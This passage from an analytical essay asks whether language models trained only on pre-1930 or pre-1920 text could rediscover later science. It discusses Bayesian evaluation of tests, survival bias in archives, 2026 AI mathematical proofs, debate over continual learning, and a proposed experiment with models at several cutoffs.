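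| Test | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, weak controls | 5% | 2% | 71% | 49.2% |
| Small model, better controls | 5% | 1% | 83% | 49.0% |
| Small model, strict controls | 5% | 0.2% | 96% | 48.8% |
| Large model, strict controls | 60% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 28.6% |

In the second row, a failure is 95% likely if the discovery was within reach and 99% likely if it wasn't. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the discovery was within reach by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. GPT-1900's failures in physics are probably of this kind.

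A success can change the odds much more than a failure can. With weak controls, which leave a 2% chance of a false success, it multiplies the odds by 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. If strict controls cut that chance to 0.2%, the same answer from the same model multiplies the odds by 25.

Those controls add almost nothing to what we can learn from a failure, which is informative only when the model is good enough that we would expect it to succeed. Repeating the test with a weak model doesn't help much either. Ten independent failures like the one in the second row would lower belief to about 40%, but ten failures by one model aren't independent, because they may all come from the same gap in its training.

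The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who gave the hypothesis odds of one to ten would put its probability at 20% after a success with weak controls, and at 71% after one with strict controls. Two people who start with different odds can therefore reach different conclusions even if they agree about everything in the test.

The same formula shows why a frontier model instructed to forget is a poor substitute for a vintage one. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt stating that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a given year. But a model trained on text about relativity will probably succeed whether or not the older text was enough. If its chance of success were 95% when the older text was enough and 90% when it was not, a success would multiply the odds that the older text was enough by only 1.06.

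Picking the best of many answers can undo strict controls. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of looking right by luck, 100 attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one such answer.

### What survived to be scanned

A corpus can favour what later came true even if every document in it has the right date, because later interests shaped what libraries kept, scanned and catalogued. This survival bias is the "shadow of the future" that Evans described, and filtering out later words cannot remove it.

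Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 1900 a hundred pamphlets predicted that motor cars would replace the horse and another hundred predicted that airships would. Librarians later kept 60 of the pamphlets about cars and 20 of those about airships. If a model were trained on the surviving pamphlets, its training data would contain the correct prediction three times as often as the wrong one. This selection would favour the correct prediction by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, even though opinion in 1900 was evenly divided and the training data contained no later text.

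Survival bias can also make a discovery more prominent in the training text than it was at the time. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, in the journal of a local scientific society, and few biologists noticed it until 1900. A digital library has good reason to scan that volume now. A model with an 1890 cutoff could "rediscover" genetics from a paper that most biologists of 1890 had never seen. This isn't leakage, because the paper was already in print, but the test no longer measures what a well-read person of the time could have worked out.

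Hindsight also affects the choice of prompt. In April 1900 Lord Kelvin lectured on two "clouds" over physics: the failure to detect motion through the ether and a problem with the theory of heat. We remember the lecture because relativity and quantum theory came out of those two areas, so a tester who quotes it is not giving the model a neutral account of what puzzled physicists at the time. Other speakers named problems that led to no major discovery. A fairer test would draw problems at random from a complete series, such as every presidential address to a scientific society over twenty years.

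Sets of test questions have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues warn that their results favour events that a modern model knows, because Gemini both selected the questions and marked the answers. A strike that filled the newspapers in 1905 but was left out of later history books would probably not get into the test. They add that a right answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a later account that leaked into the training data. Recall of Mendel's 1866 paper, for example, could come from a 1920s textbook.

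A tester can reduce the bias by using sources that nobody selected afterward, such as every issue of a newspaper. Copyright registers also list many books that few libraries kept, so comparing a corpus with a register would show which subjects are underrepresented. The tester could then give more weight to the surviving books on those subjects, but could not recover an airship pamphlet that no library kept.

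### What the mathematics of 2026 settles

Recent mathematics provides much stronger evidence that language models can go beyond their training text. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems in a few months of 2026. Only a few years earlier, such models couldn't multiply numbers consistently. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 21% of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October as counterexamples, so OpenAI's model was not just searching for exceptions.

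Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, waves that focus very strongly can't stay that way, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the moment of strongest focus. Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and that the key was a new auxiliary equation. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day.

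Anthropic's result on invariant subspaces, published on 2 December, is easier to trace. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into another and preserves addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a vector out of it. When a globe turns, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

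In a five-page paper, Claude constructed an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that the operator is the limit of a sequence built from larger and larger finite-dimensional blocks, each of which gives zero if applied enough times. While working on the problem, Claude read a construction on 5 November from OpenAI's October solution to an easier version. OpenAI had kept the blocks separate, while Claude linked copies of the same block by small perturbations. Claude had the proof on 14 November.

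The answer was not in the training text, and two preprints from 2023, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, had claimed the opposite. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the formal proof in three separate checkers and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. Counterexamples for the more general Banach spaces had existed since the 1980s. The audit also removed the condition that the subspaces must be closed. The theorem is false without that condition, and the proof then failed to check, as it should.

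Testing a model on an open problem rules out most of the other explanations for a success. The answer can't leak from the training data because it isn't there, and a tester who doesn't know the answer can't give it away in the prompt, though an expert could still suggest a method. A proof checker accepts only a complete proof, so a promising idea doesn't count as a success. These results therefore refute the claim that language models can only return what is in their data.

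A weaker claim, that the models mostly recombine known methods, is more plausible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, from his own papers, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Leech and colleagues discuss a proof of a major result about the Riemann zeta function; its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. But recombination would still matter for vintage models. Xerography also combined two known effects, and a model that reached it from the literature of 1930 would have done something impressive.

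These mathematical results do not show that a model can infer facts that need new observations. A theorem follows from axioms already in print, so a proof needs no new measurement. Mathematicians can also check which of a model's answers are right. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, released results on 372, and described 63% of those as full solutions. That is about 6% of the original problems, an excellent rate when a checker can discard the failures. A forecaster in 1930 with the same success rate would have made about sixteen wrong predictions for each right one, and nobody could have told them apart until the events happened.

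Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a sequence database for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system. The agents could search the database very quickly, but it didn't contain the system's function. Human scientists did all the biochemical work, and by late September they still hadn't determined what the system does. Torres also lists twelve challenge problems in biology, which their author chose so that an ordinary laboratory could check each answer within days or weeks.

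So the results of 2026 should raise the starting odds of success for some historical targets much more than for others. Turing's paper is mostly definition and deduction, and a large vintage model now seems quite likely to be able to reach its results. Deriving the equations of general relativity from a tensor field is the same sort of work, but finding out whether dust near the sun explained Mercury's motion could not be done by deduction. The odds that a model could have inferred the electrical properties of glassy selenium should hardly change. Even for Turing's paper, success by a frontier model is only indirect evidence about a vintage model, which has had far less training.

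### Can a model with fixed weights build a new field?

Proving a theorem may be easier than spending years developing a new subject. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training a model by imitation doesn't teach it how to keep learning, so it couldn't build new fields of knowledge by itself.

Byrnes illustrates this with a deep Q network, a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error. It plays very badly at first and improves over a million steps as an algorithm changes its weights. Suppose a second network learns to predict the program's moves over that whole history, and its weights then stay fixed. To keep improving as the program did, the second network would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes grants that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could include the learning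 algorithm among its hypotheses. But a real network can represent only what its fixed calculations allow.

Byrnes therefore thinks that a language model can imitate someone who has already studied a new branch of mathematics for a month, but can't imitate the years of learning through which people create a field. In Byrnes's view, neither a longer context window nor long written reasoning solves the problem. If Byrnes is right, this is another possible explanation for a vintage model's failure. Einstein worked on gravity from 1907 to 1915 and had to learn the geometry of curved spaces along the way. A model with fixed weights would have to keep everything it learned during such a project in its notes.

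In the comments, a reader asked whether an agent that saves facts in a database is learning continually. Byrnes replied that it acquires information but no new way of understanding the world. Another reader suggested that a model could study new material in its prompt, turn it into training examples and then train on them. Byrnes answered that the learning would come from the program that runs the training, not from imitation. That answer is consistent, but it narrows his argument a good deal, because a tester could include such a program. When someone else asked whether the argument covered models also trained with reinforcement learning, Byrnes admitted he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several related claims.

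Other writers disagree about how much the limitation matters in practice. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and good memory can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* accepts that today's models forget what they learned once a conversation ends, but suggests that methods for learning through weight changes may be closer than people assume. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI answered a similar argument by pointing out that agents can take notes as they work and that developers can later retrain the model on everything it has accumulated. The reader doubted that people do anything fundamentally different. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model would draw the right lessons from such retraining without forgetting other things.

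Some of those experiments have begun. *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a November paper in which a language model improves by rewriting its own weights.

Some of the mathematical results build on one another, which shows that new results can accumulate through written text. OpenAI's proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any procedure can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in the release cite the new theorem about the zeta function. Claude similarly used a construction that was only weeks old. Byrnes, however, doubted that a model could build on a whole new science from a textbook in its prompt, and a few linked theorems in established subjects are much less than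 that.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. People still do much of the work of developing those proofs into a field of research. Byrnes's argument is a good reason not to blame the historical text when a model with fixed weights fails at a long project. It is a weaker reason to expect every AI system to fail, because a system can include further training.

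### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A family of models that differ only in size and cutoff could separate most of the rival explanations. For general relativity, the cutoffs could be chosen to fall between the steps by which the theory reached print:

| End of training text | What had reached print | What a success would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1880 | neither relativity theory | leaked text or a hint in the prompt |
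| 1906 | special relativity | the model found the equivalence principle and the rest of the theory |
| 1911 | the equivalence principle | the model found the link with curvature and the equations |
| 1914 | Einstein and Grossmann's nearly correct theory | the model corrected the equations |
| 1920 | the finished theory | recall |

The earliest and latest models are controls. If the 1880 model correctly predicts how much starlight bends, the tester should suspect the corpus or the prompt. If the 1920 model can't state or use the theory after reading about it, the earlier models' failures are uninformative. All the models should be trained on the same amount of text, because otherwise those with later cutoffs would also be better trained. The corpus would also need plenty of German text.

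For each cutoff, the tester would train models of perhaps 1.3, 4 and 13 billion parameters and give them the ladder of hints, starting with none. Suppose the smallest 1911 model needs nearly the full answer, the middle one needs the relevant facts and the largest needs only a nudge. The failures without hints would then look like a weakness of small models. If all three sizes fail at the same step and improve only when the cutoff is late enough to include a particular paper, that paper probably supplied something they couldn't work out.

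Comparing each vintage model with a model of the same size trained on modern text would show how much old prose and bad transcription hurt the vintage model on tasks where the date doesn't matter. The modern models' training data would include relativity, so their answers to the main question would count only as recall. To test Byrnes's objection, the tester could continue training a copy of the largest 1911 model on its own calculations, keeping only those that a program had checked, and compare it with a copy whose weights stay fixed.

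Before training begins, an independent group should deposit a sealed list of targets, along with the prompts, the number of attempts and the marking rules. The list should be long enough that one lucky success doesn't decide the result, and should include false ideas as well as true ones. The people who train the models shouldn't see the list. Bilder's rule about later terms and ideas would apply to every prompt.

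Finding enough text would be harder than finding the computing power. The largest models would each need 260 billion tokens, while TypewriterLM's whole corpus up to 1913 has 54 billion, so the models with the earliest cutoffs would have to train on the same books many times. The eighteen models, from five cutoffs and one set of twins, would together need about 6.6 times the computation that talkie used. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of a model's size, so the smaller models add little to that total.
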